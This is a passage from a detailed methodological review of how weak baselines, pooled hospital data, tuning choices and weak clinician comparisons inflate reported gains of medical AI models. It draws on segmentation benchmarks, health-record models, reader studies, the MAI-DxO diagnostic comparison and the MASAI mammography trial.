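SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is the multiplier for k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is now the number of hospitals. If the five gains are exact, τ is 0.029 and the interval is 0.03 ± 2.78 × √(0.029² + 0.013²), or about −0.06 to 0.12. On these assumptions, the new model has about a one-in-five chance of doing no better than the baseline at the next hospital.

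Treating each gain as exact means attributing all the variation to real differences between hospitals. If each hospital had tested only 200 patients, each gain would have a standard error of 0.027, and chance alone could explain most of the spread. The estimate of τ would fall to about 0.011, and the prediction interval would narrow to about −0.02 to 0.08. Less data oddly gives a narrower interval here because five small hospitals provide very little information about τ, and the formula does not account for the uncertainty in its estimate.

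Prediction intervals from a few hospitals are rough. An older rule with k − 2 degrees of freedom gives −0.07 to 0.13 for the same five gains. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) shows by simulation that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many meta-analyses, and that any single interval based on a few studies may cover far more or fewer. Deeks and colleagues suggest using prediction intervals when there are at least five studies. A rough interval for a new hospital is still more useful than a precise one that ignores differences between hospitals.

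*COMBIO* (2026) describes a formula that predicts death from routine blood tests. Its average AUROC across 112 hospitals was 0.704, with a confidence interval of 0.696 to 0.711. Results at individual hospitals varied much more widely than that interval, with the middle half ranging from 0.674 to 0.725. The researchers estimated that about 55% of the variation reflected real differences between hospitals rather than chance.

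The same method works for gains. *Use of Repeated Blood Pressure and Cholesterol Measurements* combines the change in c-index across many cohorts. Among people with at least two follow-up blood pressure readings, one way of using the repeated measurements raised the c-index by 0.0072 (95% confidence interval 0.0030 to 0.0115). Chance did not explain about 44% of the variation between cohorts, so even a small, well-established gain can differ from place to place.

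### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to report the centre-only AUROC next to the pooled one. This needs no new modelling, and a value near 0.50 rules out the simplest version of the problem. Authors can also report the gain at each hospital, with an average and a prediction interval. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) does this because a model could raise its pooled AUROC by telling apart cohorts with different response rates.

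Results from small hospitals are unstable, and AUROC can't be calculated for a hospital where nobody had the outcome. The breast cancer study required each cohort to have at least 30 pairs of patients, one who responded and one who didn't. The blood-test study could use only 112 of 199 hospitals. Leaving out small hospitals shifts the evidence towards large ones, where a model may work best.

The average within-centre c-index also depends on how the centres are weighted. van Klaveren and colleagues tested a model that predicts death after a brain injury in 2,081 patients at 35 European centres, half of which had 33 patients or fewer. The overall c-index was 0.80. The within-centre average was 0.75 if every centre counted equally and 0.84 if the centres with the most precise estimates counted most. Their random-effects estimate was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.95. Using the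 same weights for both models should make a gain less sensitive to this choice, but a team that chooses the weights after seeing the results can still pick those that make the gain look larger.

Leave-one-centre-out evaluation of both models takes more computing time, because the team has to repeat every step of model building in each round. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* describes a study that did so, retuning its machine-learning model each time it left out one of five groups of Norwegian hospitals. For a large neural network this may take too much computing time, and holding out a few hospitals once is a reasonable compromise. With few centres, the results are also very uncertain. Results from different rounds aren't fully independent either, since any two rounds share most of their training data.

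Treating the baseline equally means refitting it on data from the same hospitals as the new model, or at least recalibrating it with the same local data. This is quick for a regression but takes skill and effort for rival neural networks, and the new model's developers have little incentive to make that effort. Bassi and colleagues avoided this problem by inviting the inventors of 19 algorithms to train their own on the same 5,195 scans from 76 hospitals. Bassi's team then tested the algorithms on scans that the inventors had never seen. This is probably the fairest arrangement available, but it took 14 teams and a large private test set, and few medical problems attract that much interest.

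Pooling data from several hospitals can still be useful for training. A hospital with 40 patients can't build a useful model alone, as the weak local models in the 50-site study suggest, and pooling may be the only option for a rare disease. Collins and colleagues advise using all the available data to develop a model. The problems arise when researchers rank patients from all the hospitals together in the test.

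Small hospitals can still contribute to a within-centre test. Researchers can group them by region, as the covid-19 and spinal surgery studies did, although differences between hospitals in the same region then affect the ranking again. They can also count only pairs of patients from the same hospital and add up the pairs over all hospitals. A hospital with one sick patient and 20 healthy ones is far too small for an AUROC of its own, but it adds 20 fair comparisons. Large hospitals then dominate, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of patients, and the total doesn't show how much the gain varies between hospitals.

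## Experiments that repeat comparisons under equal conditions

The most direct way to check a claimed gain is to rerun both models on the same data with similar care. Researchers have done this mostly with public datasets of scans and hospital records, and much of the gain often disappears. The gains that remain tend to appear when models are tested on images from other hospitals or trained on few patients with known outcomes.

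### One X-ray dataset, one change at a time

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* tests how well models recognise pneumonia in a popular public set of children's chest X-rays, released by Kermany and colleagues in 2018. The researchers took eight image networks already trained on other images and trained them all the same way, three times each. They removed duplicate images, kept each child's X-rays together and tested on the 618 images left in the official test set.

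They then changed only whether the pretrained networks were fine-tuned, which adjusts all the weights to the new images, or frozen, with only the final layer trained. Switching from freezing to fine-tuning changed the AUROC by 0.044 on average, ranging from no change for DenseNet-121 to 0.103 for EfficientNet-B0. It also changed the ranking, with DenseNet-121 second of the eight networks when all were frozen and sixth when all were fine-tuned.

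Fine-tuning only one of two networks can create an apparent gain. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.949 and a frozen VGG-16 had 0.906, so a team that fine-tuned only its own network could report a gain of 0.043. When both were fine-tuned, VGG-16 led by 0.008.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning matters more than the choice of network, because the eight fine-tuned networks differ by only 0.026 in AUROC. But their results table lists AUROCs from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081. The best six networks lie within 0.028 of each other, and fine-tuning changed their AUROCs by 0.031 on average, so fine-tuning and the choice of network mattered about equally among them. The other two networks were clearly worse.

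The decision threshold had a larger effect, measured by balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of sick and healthy children classified correctly). Replacing the default threshold of 0.5 with one chosen on separate validation images changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average. ResNet-50 went from 0.709 to 0.828, while the smaller ResNet-18 went from 0.723 to 0.768. A team that chose a threshold for ResNet-18 but left ResNet-50 at the default would report a gain of 0.059 for ResNet-18, even though ResNet-50 scores higher when both thresholds are chosen on validation images.

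### Models that recognise where an image came from

The same study includes the classifier mentioned earlier that used only file properties. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.992 within the training images to 0.496 on the official test set. The X-rays of sick and healthy children must have been stored or processed differently when the training set was put together.

Two earlier studies of this dataset merged the official training and test images, split them again, and reported accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988. The network with the highest AUROC in the 2026 study had an accuracy of 0.858 on the untouched test set. Nobody has shown that the earlier networks relied on traces of file processing, and they also differed from the 2026 network in other ways. But a team that copied 0.858 as its baseline and tested its own model on a merged split could claim a large gain without having a better model.

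This problem has a longer history in hospital images. In 2018 Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and often did worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported that networks for detecting covid-19 on X-rays relied on shortcuts, such as text markers on the image, and lost much of their accuracy on images from new hospitals. The same year, Howard and colleagues found that networks could identify which hospital supplied a pathology slide, even after the researchers had standardised its colours.

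Of the recent successors, the 2026 experiment on speech recordings described earlier gives the clearest evidence of cause, because equalising depression rates between collections removed nearly all of the inflated performance. The Kermany study adds a check that is easy to copy, in which the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell training images from official test images. It had an AUROC of 0.70 overall and 0.90 for healthy children, against 0.54 when they used it to separate their own training and validation images. The official test set therefore differs systematically from the training set, though the difference can't be identified from the published records.

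Tables of patient data can contain a different shortcut, called target leakage, in which a predictor partly gives away the outcome. For example, a model might predict heart disease from whether the patient takes heart medication. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares ten kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks, under one protocol. The researchers repeated every run with five random seeds, did all tuning on validation data and used the test data once per run. They concluded that leakage affected reported accuracy more than the kind of model did.

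### Newer segmentation methods against a well-tuned older one

The largest group of repeated comparisons is in segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour on a scan. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two. It runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as a percentage. The standard network is U-Net, from 2015. In 2018 a group at the German Cancer Research Center released nnU-Net, software that automatically sets up a U-Net for each new dataset, choosing settings such as image resolution and batch size.

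Papers continued to report that newer kinds of network beat U-Net. In *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024), Isensee, Wald and colleagues retrained 19 configurations of old and new methods on six public datasets, using the same five-fold splits and the same type of graphics card for every method. They let methods configure themselves where possible, and otherwise used each method's closest published settings or its defaults.

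Four of the methods were based on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. All four scored below the original nnU-Net on five of the six datasets, and two scored higher on the sixth, a set of heart scans. On kidney tumours, where the differences between methods were clearest, the four scored between 75.9 and 84.6, and nnU-Net scored 86.0.

The most informative comparison involved U-Mamba, which adds a newer kind of layer called Mamba to a U-Net. Its developers had not tested the same network without those layers, so Isensee and colleagues did. With Mamba layers in the deepest part of the network, the score was within 0.25 points of the control on every dataset and lower on three of the six. Isensee and colleagues attribute the original gain to residual connections, links that let information skip some layers, which U-Mamba's U-Net had and the baseline didn't.

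One newer network, MedNeXt, beat the original nnU-Net on all six datasets, by up to 2.2 points, but it took 68 hours to train, compared with 9 for nnU-Net. A larger nnU-Net that trained for 35 hours came within 0.1 points of MedNeXt on kidney tumours and 0.2 on abdominal organs, so it achieved most of the gain on these two datasets. Giving the baseline less computing power is therefore another way to weaken it.

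Isensee and colleagues developed nnU-Net, so they had a stake in the result. They also ran most of the rival methods inside their own framework, which may suit U-Nets better than transformers.

### Letting inventors train their own algorithms

Touchstone, the benchmark by Bassi and colleagues described earlier, avoids the first objection because the inventors of its 19 algorithms each trained their own. Besides the 5,160 test scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital, it has 743 from ten institutes of the University Hospital Basel. These are the average Dice scores over nine organs and blood vessels for seven of the algorithms:

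| Algorithm | Johns Hopkins | Basel |
|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| MedFormer | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| STU-Net-L | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| Plain U-Net (in nnU-Net) | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| ResEncL (in nnU-Net) | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| Swin UNETR | 84.8 | 55.8 |
| SAM-Adapter | 73.4 | 28.8 |

The plain U-Net was within 0.3 points of the best algorithm at Johns Hopkins and within 0.7 at Basel. A version of STU-Net with 47 times as many parameters as the U-Net led it by 0.1 points at one site and 0.4 at the other. MedNeXt and MedFormer won at Johns Hopkins but fell behind the U-Net at Basel.

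The bigger differences were between sites. Every algorithm did worse on the Basel scans than on the Johns Hopkins scans, but the U-Net lost about 7 points and Swin UNETR lost 29. A paper that compared the two only at Johns Hopkins would report a gain of 4 points for the U-Net, and one that used only Basel would report more than 26. Basel is a less clean test of performance at unseen hospitals, because the training data included 485 other scans from the same collection. Bassi and colleagues found that the Basel training and test scans still differed substantially.

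The size of the test set also mattered. Once the researchers allowed for chance, at most four algorithms tied for first place on any organ in the Johns Hopkins set, compared with up to eight in the smaller Basel set.

Touchstone also includes a small experiment on correcting training labels. Participants had noticed errors, and Bassi's team estimated that 32.4% of the labels for the aorta, the body's main artery, were wrong. After corrections cut that to 5.4%, the team retrained ResEncL. Its average rose from 88.8 to 89.5 at Johns Hopkins and from 82.7 to 84.5 at Basel, which put it ahead of every algorithm trained on the old labels. That comparison is unfair because the other algorithms never got the corrected labels.

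Bassi and colleagues caution that three of their four overall winners ran inside nnU-Net, so the advantage could come from the type of network or from the way nnU-Net prepares data and trains models. Separating the two would take controlled experiments on all 19 algorithms, which they considered too expensive.

### Later segmentation studies

In *U-Bench*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 100 variants of U-Net with the original on 28 datasets of ten kinds of medical image. They trained on 20 of the datasets and kept eight for testing on images from new sources. On the sources used in training, more than 80% of the variants showed no statistically significant improvement. On new sources, the gains were larger and more often significant.

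The finding about new sources may depend partly on the baseline. Tang and colleagues used the variants' official settings and simple data augmentation (random rotations and flips of the training images) rather than nnU-Net's heavier training recipe. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, show that this recipe can matter a lot on new sources. They used it to train a U-Net to outline bowel polyps, with a standard data split. On images from two other collections, their U-Net scored 0.226 and 0.234 higher than the published U-Net results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

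Kutlusan and Li built this stronger baseline to test a foundation model, a large model trained on general data and then adapted to particular tasks. They used DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million ordinary images, and adapted 2.7% of its parameters to each medical task. They compared it with two U-Nets trained from scratch, using images of polyps, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of skin lesions.

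On polyp images from the same sources as the training data, the foundation model had no advantage, averaging 0.878 against 0.880 for the plain U-Net. On breast images, both U-Nets scored higher than the foundation model, though that test had only 54 images. The foundation model scored higher on all eight sets from other sources, by 0.008 to 0.073 over the plain U-Net.

Results on the ETIS polyp collection, one of those eight, show why the stronger baseline was worth building. The foundation model scored 0.698, the well-trained U-Net 0.632 and the published U-Net about 0.398. The foundation model's gain was 0.066 over the well-trained U-Net. It would have been about 0.300 over the published one, mostly because that U-Net was poorly trained.

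The smaller gain looks real. When Kutlusan and Li trained on only 326 polyp images and tried five ways of improving the U-Nets, the best was still 0.103 behind the foundation model on images from other sources. However, two of the eight differences were smaller than the variation they saw when they repeated the same run, and one of the polyp sets turned out to consist entirely of images from another. The foundation model also outlined nothing on 10 of 380 images in one collection, although each contained a polyp, while the plain U-Net always outlined something. Missing a polyp completely is probably worse for a patient than outlining it badly.

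*MedDINOv3* (2025) reports the opposite pattern by task. Its adapted foundation model beat nnU-Net by 2.6 points on one set of abdominal organs and by 5.49 on another, BTCV, but only matched it on kidney and liver tumours. The larger gain is less reliable because BTCV has 30 scans, and Isensee and colleagues had found that results on it varied more between data splits for a single method than between methods.

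The nnU-Net group has since published a new network of its own. Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025), in *MedNeXt-v2*, trained it and eight others from scratch on four public datasets, where it averaged 88.03. Its gain depends heavily on which of the others counts as the baseline:

| Baseline | Average Dice score | Gain of MedNeXt-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| UNETR | 81.25 | 6.78 |
| Swin UNETR | 85.07 | 2.96 |
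| nnU-Net | 87.20 | 0.83 |
| ResEnc-L | 87.62 | 0.41 |
| MedNeXt-v1 | 87.74 | 0.29 |

All five baselines are published networks that a paper could reasonably cite. Even 0.29 may be too high, because the group also used these datasets to develop MedNeXt-v2. To their credit, Roy and colleagues print the whole table and don't claim that the network is a complicated innovation. Their larger claim is that, after training on 18,000 CT scans, it does better than seven other pretrained models. They tested this on six further datasets.

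### Health-record models against tuned simple models

Researchers train foundation models for health records on the coded histories of many patients, which include diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, then adapt the models to predict particular outcomes. The usual simple baseline is gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

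Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, used one framework to rebuild 12 models published over the past decade. They tested the models on 40 prediction tasks, 20 from each of two American intensive-care datasets. Clinical experts supplied half the tasks, and the other half involved predicting whether a randomly chosen event would occur within a randomly chosen time. To equalise effort, they gave every model to the same AI coding agent, with the same template, tests and human review.

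A tree model ranked first on average in all four combinations of dataset and task type. It used 5,983,579 features in one dataset and 1,103,767 in the other, summarising every code in the records over many time windows. Another tree model, built in the older way from a small set of features chosen by clinicians, did much worse than both the first model and the recent neural networks. A paper that used this smaller model as its baseline could truthfully report that neural networks beat boosted trees, even though the same networks would lose to the model with more features.

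A logistic regression on the same kind of wide features finished among the bottom three in every setting, so simplicity alone didn't explain the result. The wide tree model was one of the slowest to train. A neural network that came second in three settings and third in the other trained in far less time, so it might suit a hospital with limited computing power better.

In about one in six comparisons between two models on the clinical tasks, the model that did better had the worse average over all tasks in that setting. A gain on a single task is therefore weak evidence that one method is generally better.

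McDermott helped build both the winning tree pipeline and the runner-up, though treating every model the same way limits how much that could have influenced the result. The original developers of the other models didn't check the rebuilt versions. Pollet and McDermott also didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so small differences in the middle of the ranking may be due to chance.

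An earlier study at the same university, with Pollet among its authors, found better results for foundation models. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on 14 tasks with data from Columbia and from one of the two datasets above. The best, MOTOR, had an average rank for discrimination of 1.8 at Columbia, compared with 3.6 for the best conventional model. MOTOR's lead was largest when few patients had known outcomes, and the best foundation model's lead often shrank as the number of such patients rose from 100 to 100,000. MOTOR was worse calibrated than the conventional model at Columbia.

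MOTOR was also one of the 12 models in the 2026 study, where it performed worse than the wide trees. A stronger baseline is one possible reason, but the two studies also used different tasks and adapted MOTOR differently, so comparing them can't show whether the baseline was the cause.

Jeanselme and colleagues also tested a foundation model trained at Stanford on Columbia patients, fitting only the final prediction step on Columbia data. It did worse than both the same type of model trained at Columbia and the conventional models. Records differ between the two hospitals, with an average of 118 distinct events per patient per year at Columbia and 29 at Stanford. A gain over a local baseline at Stanford would have been weak evidence of how the model would perform at Columbia.

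Results on EHRSHOT, a public dataset from Stanford, depend on both the task and the features. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) lists leaderboard results in which a pretrained model called CLMBR has an average AUROC of 0.824 for outcomes such as readmission, compared with 0.774 for boosted trees. For predicting new diagnoses, logistic regression scores higher than CLMBR, at 0.749 compared with 0.707.

In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) gave the simple models better features on the same dataset. They grouped diagnosis and drug codes into 388 categories and counted each category separately for the past year and for the time before it. Models built on these counts had the highest AUROC on five of eight tasks. A pipeline of language models that summarised each record in words led on the other three, and CLMBR led on none. These figures are based on only the first prediction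 for each patient, so they aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

Some gains remain against a stronger baseline. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) first compares foundation models with boosted trees that used only diagnoses, then adds medication, procedures and demographics to the trees. Against these stronger trees, one foundation model's predictions made three years before diagnosis were only comparable to the trees' predictions made one year before. MOTOR's three-year predictions were still better than the trees' one-year predictions for many cancers, including breast, lung and pancreatic cancer. This is a strong result because predicting further ahead is normally harder.

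### What such experiments cannot show

These experiments can show that a particular gain shrinks or disappears under particular conditions, but not how common inflated gains are in the literature, because researchers didn't choose the methods at random. Isensee and colleagues picked prominent methods whose claims they doubted, so even if most of those claims failed, most published claims might still hold up.

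The 100 variants in U-Bench come closer to a broad sample, but the results do not show that over 80% of the papers behind them were wrong. Tang and colleagues picked widely used variants with public code and tested them on their own selection of datasets instead of repeating each paper's comparison. A variant designed for one kind of image may improve results on those images but not on others.

A repetition can also fail because the team made mistakes in rebuilding the model or gave it unsuitable settings. Kutlusan and Li nearly made this kind of error themselves. In an early run, they trained the whole foundation model with a single learning rate, and it looked clearly worse than the version in which they adapted only a few parameters. The large difference disappeared when they used a better training schedule.

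Public datasets also limit the conclusions, because they cover only the few problems for which hospitals have released data. To estimate how often published gains depend on weak baselines or small test sets, researchers need to select papers by a fixed rule and check the baselines and test sets in each one.

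## Comparisons with clinicians and usual care

Researchers can't retrain clinicians on the study's data as they can an older model. The strength of a clinician baseline depends on which doctors the research team includes, what information it gives them and which cases it shows them.

### How a reader study works

Researchers first establish the correct answer for each case, for example from a biopsy or a panel of specialists, independently of the clinicians in the study, who are called readers. In an assisted comparison, like the fracture study described earlier, each reader interprets the cases with and without the model's output, usually weeks apart so that memory of the cases fades. In a standalone comparison, the model and the readers interpret the same cases separately, and the researchers compare their accuracy.

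A standalone comparison can show that a model reads a study's images better than the participating doctors do. Testing whether doctors do better with the model requires an assisted design, in which they use it, because they may overrule the model when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

Standalone comparisons can also make a model look better than equally skilled doctors. A model returns a probability, so researchers can draw its whole ROC curve, which plots the share of sick patients it catches (sensitivity) against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags at every threshold. A doctor who answers yes or no supplies a single point. Suppose a model and two doctors each have an underlying AUROC of 0.85, and their impressions follow the normal distributions used earlier. One doctor needs strong evidence to say yes, and has a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity (the share of healthy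 patients correctly cleared) of 90%. The other needs less evidence, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 57%. Their average is 74% on both measures. At a specificity of 74%, the model has a sensitivity of 80%, so it appears to beat the average doctor by 6 points, but only because the two doctors use different thresholds.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing the model with each doctor separately, at that doctor's own specificity. They can also ask doctors to rate their suspicion on a scale, then calculate an AUROC for each doctor.

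### How the human baseline becomes weak

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard review of studies comparing deep learning on medical images with doctors. It is now dated, but its counts show how researchers built their human baselines. The review searched for studies published between 2010 and June 2019 in which at least one of the doctors was an expert, and found 81 that were non-randomised.

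The median study had five clinicians, four of them experts. Specialists disagree with each other, and a panel of four may be weaker than average by chance. If the accuracy of specialists in some field varied with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average of four would have a 95% interval of about 8 points either side. Beating those four by 5 points wouldn't show that a model beats specialists in general. With 20 specialists, the interval would shrink to about 2 points either side. Adding test images doesn't solve this problem.

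Including less experienced doctors in the comparison group lowers its average performance. Suppose four specialists are right on 88% of cases and four trainees on 76%. The group's average is 82%, so a model that is right on 85% scores 3 points above the group but 3 points below the specialists. Of the 81 studies, 45 included non-experts, but 41 of those also reported the experts' results separately, so a careful reader could usually compare the model with the experts alone. Trainees are the right baseline for a tool meant for trainees, as long as the paper makes that clear.

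In 33 of the studies, the readers saw only the image, without the patient's age, symptoms or earlier scans. The models typically received only the image too, so the studies fairly compare how well each reads isolated images, but they are a poor basis for claiming that the model would outperform a doctor at work. The same applies when researchers forbid reference books, guidelines or a colleague's opinion.

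The share of sick patients in a test set also affects how much a gain matters. Among the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the median test set had the disease in 44% of cases. Researchers enrich test sets this way because a realistic sample would contain too few sick patients to measure sensitivity. Suppose a model catches 5 more of every 100 sick patients than doctors do and wrongly flags 2 more of every 100 healthy ones. In 1,000 cases with 44% disease, it finds 22 more sick patients and raises 11 more false alarms, and its accuracy is about 1 point higher than the doctors'. In a screening programme where 5 in 1,000 people have the disease, the same model finds one extra case for every 80 extra false alarms, and its accuracy is 2 points lower.

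Readers also know that they are in a study and that no patient depends on their answer. Some probably take less care than usual, and others may flag more cases because they expect a test set to contain many diseased cases. Nobody can correct for these effects from the published numbers.

Only 9 of the 81 studies were prospective, meaning researchers collected cases as they arose instead of taking them from an archive, and only 6 of those took place in a real clinical setting. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the 81 to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of faults in the analysis, such as too few participants or no allowance for overfitting. The median test set had 337 cases.

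The claims were much stronger than the study designs justified. Of the 81 abstracts, 61 described the model as at least comparable to clinicians, and 23 of those called it superior. None of the 23 mentioned that prospective trials were still needed. Seven papers stated that doctors could start using the algorithm, although only two of those algorithms had been tested prospectively in a real clinic.

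Some of these models may well have been as good as the doctors, since a high risk of bias doesn't make a claim false. The review covers only imaging and predates both CONSORT-AI and TRIPOD+AI. It found only two published randomised trials, whereas by April 2026 Ko and colleagues could review 74 reports of trials of generative AI alone.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system and 21 doctors

A more recent comparison showed a much larger gap between machine and doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested language models on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each doctor or model started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis, whereas most earlier tests gave the model a complete case summary. A second language model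 held the case file and released a finding only on request. If someone ordered a test that the original article didn't mention, it made up a plausible result. A third model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct.

The Microsoft system, called MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, for instance, and another argues against the favourite. These are the main results, with the estimated average cost of visits and tests per case:

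| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. This difference probably doesn't favor the models, which tended to do better on the 56. Most of those cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory of the published answers is unlikely to explain the result.

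The human baseline was weak in several of the ways described above. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that such doctors might refer complex cases to specialists. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive, so it is not surprising that the best doctor got 41% right.

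The doctors were also not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues explain that the original cases are online, so a doctor could have searched for the answer, and that some search engines display AI-written summaries that might give hints. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own diagnostic ability rather than that of any AI tool they used.

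The first reason is a good one, since a doctor who finds the published case hasn't diagnosed anything. But the ban also took away guidelines and drug references, which doctors look up all the time, and an offline textbook would not have revealed the answers. Nobody knows how much a textbook would have helped the doctors, but it seems unlikely to close a gap of 60 points. Access to o3, which a doctor with a computer can have, might close most of it.

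The choice of baseline also affects how much of the gain can be attributed to the system itself. The best version scored 66 points higher than the doctors but only 7 points higher than o3 with a simple prompt. The no-budget version scored 3 points higher than o3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the gain over doctors therefore came from the underlying model. The panel's clearer contribution with o3 was lower cost, because the budgeted version matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the money. Even that comparison favors the panel, because one of its members had the job of vetoing expensive tests. The simple prompt told models to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and did not mention cost.

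No patient in the set was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone who didn't have one. They say they don't know whether the gains carry over to everyday conditions. They also ask whether a model with this range should be compared with a single doctor or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. The team is the fairer baseline for patients who have access to one. For a patient in a remote clinic with one generalist, the 21 doctors may be close to the right baseline, though that generalist, unlike them, could look things up.

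### Doctors with and without a language model

A hospital needs to know whether its doctors do better with a language model than with their usual resources. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial of 50 American doctors. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as online medical references, and one group could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

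Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors with ordinary resources. The difference of 2 points had a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 8, so the trial didn't show that access to the model helped. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary resources. A study that made only this last comparison would have reported a large gain for AI, but a hospital that gave its doctors access to GPT-4 might have seen almost none of that gain.

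Neither study can be used to explain the other's results, because their cases, models and scoring differ. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and doctors have since had more practice with such tools. But the trial's control arm, in which doctors could use their usual references, is a sounder baseline than doctors working from memory.

### What the control arm shows

In a randomised trial in a clinic, the main choices for the control arm are a doctor working without the software, usual care at that hospital, and an established procedure that already includes a safeguard, such as a second reader.

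The two published trials in the review by Nagendran and colleagues had very different control arms. In one, 1,058 patients had a colonoscopy with or without a polyp detector. Doctors found adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients with the detector and 20% without it. Doctors in the control arm worked unaided, so, as in the invented polyp trial, the result can't show whether the detector works better than a nurse watching the screen. The doctors also knew when the software was on and may have looked harder. The researchers therefore planned a second trial with sham software in the control arm, to separate the effect of the detector's information from that of extra attention.

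The other trial enrolled 350 children at Chinese eye clinics and compared an AI system for diagnosing cataracts with a strong baseline, senior consultants. The consultants diagnosed correctly 99% of the time and the system 87%. On whether to operate, the consultants were right 97% of the time and the system 71%. In an earlier non-randomised study, the system had reached 98% on diagnosis and 93% on whether to operate. The system may still be useful, since it took 2.8 minutes per diagnosis and the consultants took 8.5.

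"Usual care" is hard to interpret as a control because it differs between hospitals. A warning system may help a lot on a ward where nurses measure vital signs twice a day but not at all on one where they measure them hourly. Readers need to know what usual care consisted of to judge whether to expect the same gain elsewhere.

### Double reading in the MASAI trial

In the control arm of MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial described earlier, two radiologists read each mammogram. This is a strong baseline because it is the standard in Sweden. In the other arm, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists in both arms were doing their normal jobs on ordinary screening patients, so the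 distortions of a reader study did not apply.

In the final results, published in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues report a non-inferior rate of interval cancers with AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms. The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), but the researchers present these counts as descriptive and did not test them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that, with AI, radiologists detected 29% more cancers at screening and had 44% less reading to do.

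Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. Interval cancers, which surface after a clear screening, numbered about 82 with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11. The extra detections therefore far outnumbered the interval cancers avoided. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would have been found at the next screening or later, and finding them early could still help. Others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity can't distinguish between the two, because every cancer found at screening raises it. The gain in sensitivity held for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, in-situ ones, which is reassuring but doesn't settle whether the extra cancers would have caused harm.

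News reports presented the non-inferior result as a gain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the strategy cut breast cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, and AusDoc put the same figure in its headline, but the confidence interval given earlier also includes no reduction. The evidence better supports the claim that screening with AI found more cancers than two radiologists did, with no more false alarms and much less work.

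A strong control arm also limits where the result applies. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Adding the software there would probably raise detection more than it did in Sweden, because single reading is a weaker baseline, but it would not save a second reading, because there usually isn't one.

### Epic's sepsis model

Many systems reach hospitals without a trial, and at first the only performance figures available are the vendor's. The best-known example is a model that warns staff when a patient is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

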